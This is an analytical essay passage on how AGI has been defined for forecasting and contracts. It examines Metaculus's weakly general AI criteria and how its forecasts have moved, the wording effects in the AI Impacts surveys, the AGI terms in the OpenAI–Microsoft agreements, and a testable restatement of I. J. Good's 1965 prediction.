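The most-watched attempt to define AGI by fixed tests is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a single system that can meet four criteria, each easy for a typical college-educated person. Metaculus decides whether a system has met them, and the question can stay open until 2200.

The system has to score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, well above the 600 or so required. But the developers must also have used fewer than ten SAT exams to train the system. Companies train models on much of the internet and rarely disclose exactly what they used, so a model could score high enough without anyone outside the company being able to confirm that it met the training limit.

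It also requires a score of 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. GPT-3 scored about 78% on a large version called WinoGrande, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Newer models would very likely pass, but developers have largely stopped reporting the test because they no longer learn much from it.

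The conversation criterion requires a machine to do well enough on a Turing test to win the Loebner Prize's silver award, which nobody had won when the contest ended. Metaculus interprets the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four criteria for that reason. The experiments in which models fooled students and online volunteers don't quite meet it. An informed judge could also identify a machine by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a polite refusal, so safety training can make a capable model fail.

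The remaining criterion involves *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game in which a player collects keys and avoids traps. The system has to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game was notorious among researchers because rewards are so rare that a program learning by trial and error hardly ever finds out what it did right. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score in 2020, but only after billions of frames of practice, and 100 hours at 60 frames a second allows only about 22 million. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that this criterion keeps the question open.

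Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, agrees. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said in February 2026 that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, so only the game was left. His count is generous, since GPT-3 scored well below 90% on WinoGrande. More importantly, he credited three different models, but the question requires a single system that can do all the tasks and explain what it is doing.

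A current model might well learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Planned Obsolescence reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. But *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, while players can take their time over each decision in *Pokémon*. Companies also have little commercial reason to test their models on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The community's median date has moved both ways. The Decoder reported the 2020 figure, and the others appeared on Metaculus.

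| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median date moved sixteen months later, while AI systems improved rapidly on almost every benchmark. A median date moves later just because time passes and the question stays open, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters lost confidence in AI.

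The August 2025 forecast put a 25% chance on dates before 9 January 2026, and 50% on dates before 19 April 2027. If probability built up evenly between those dates, about 36% of it had run out by late July 2026. Someone who had learned nothing in the meantime except that the question was still open would have to divide the remaining 64% in half. The new median would fall where the old forecast reached 68%:

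0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68

The old forecast reached 75% in June 2030, so linear interpolation puts it at 68% in mid-2029. Interpolation probably gives too late a date, but the actual July median was nearly a year earlier than mid-2029. Forecasters may therefore have become slightly more hopeful, and the shift doesn't show that they had become more pessimistic.

Metaculus's harder question, on when the first "general" AI system will arrive, gives better evidence. Its tests include a long adversarial Turing test and a complex manual task. The median forecast moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026, while the date for the weaker system moved later. If forecasters had lost faith in AI, they should have moved both dates later. It is much more likely that they noticed nobody was running the weaker question's old tests. By October 2026, after Astra's release, the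 medians were September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one.

Some forecasters may also be predicting their own idea of AGI without rereading the criteria. If so, the median mixes forecasts about several different events, which the criteria were supposed to prevent.

### The same machines in two wordings

The research group AI Impacts has shown how much a question's wording can matter. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts that in 2016 Katja Grace emailed leading AI scientists a long list of questions and received 352 replies. Her group repeated the survey in 2022 and in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part.

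The group asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. It assigned the questions at random, so the two sets of respondents should have held similar views on average. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

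In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a difference of 69 years. This is hard to justify, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap was much smaller at the 10% level, where respondents gave 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

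Question order may explain part of it. People who were asked the occupation question had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon's working day may find it harder to imagine a machine taking over all of it. Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. A skeptic can quote 2116 from the 2023 survey as the experts' view and a proponent can quote 2047, both accurately. AI Impacts fixed the wording in advance, but this didn't ensure that respondents had a settled opinion about either event.

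### AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because money depended on it. Their early agreements gave Microsoft rights only to technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, using the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, but "most" could also mean just over half. The board would have had to choose between these readings, and it had an interest in the answer.

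In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence, though deciding whether a system "could generate" that much still requires a prediction. Profit is also a poor measure of generality. A program that only designed drugs might earn enough to pass, while a general system might fall short if competitors copied it at once.

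The agreement of October 2025 let an independent panel of experts decide whether AGI had been reached, but it also reduced what depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's rights to models and products were to run until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first. Its rights to confidential research methods were to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came sooner. The lawyers couldn't make the term "AGI" precise, so they tied some of the consequences to dates, much as Vinge had replaced "within thirty years" with calendar years.

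### A version of Good's forecast that could fail

In 1965, I. J. Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. He set a clear date, but he gave no numerical probability and did not say how to measure "far surpass" in his definition of such a machine. Todd quotes a definition that could supply the measure. The AI Futures group, which includes the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, defines a superintelligent system as one that is ahead of the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best people and the median professional.

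With this definition, Good could have written:

> By 31 December 2000, one machine will outperform the best human specialist in at least 95 of the 100 intellectual occupations on the attached list. In each of those 95, its margin over the specialist will be at least twice the specialist's margin over the median professional. I give this a 60% chance. Three judges, named now along with their replacements, will test the best machine anyone offers them in 2000. If nobody offers one, the forecast has failed. If a machine passes, I give an 80% chance that within two years it will, with no human help beyond the request, design a successor that beats it on the same list.

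The forecast would have failed on 31 December 2000, even if nobody had run the test, and its 60% probability would have given it a Brier score of 0.36. The claim about the successor applied only if a machine passed, so it would have been void, and critics could not have justifiably said that the missed date refuted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

The 60% and 80% in the new wording are invented, since nobody knows what odds Good had in mind. The new wording also replaces "all the intellectual activities of any man" with 95 occupations out of 100, so a machine could pass while a human philosopher still outclassed it. The list would contain only jobs that existed in 1965, and developers who had seen it could build a machine for those jobs and nothing else. Keeping the list secret would prevent that, but then the public couldn't check that the judges had kept to it.

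The measure also works better for some occupations than for others. A grader can use ratings to measure how far the chess champion is ahead of a typical professional, but historians and novelists have no such ratings. A careful forecaster would be tempted to replace those occupations with ones that are easier to score, which would shift the list toward the work that machines learn soonest.

Good's claim that the machine would "transform society in an unimaginable way" doesn't appear in the new version. He could have replaced it with a figure for economic growth or the length of the working week, but people in 1965 could easily imagine changes in either.
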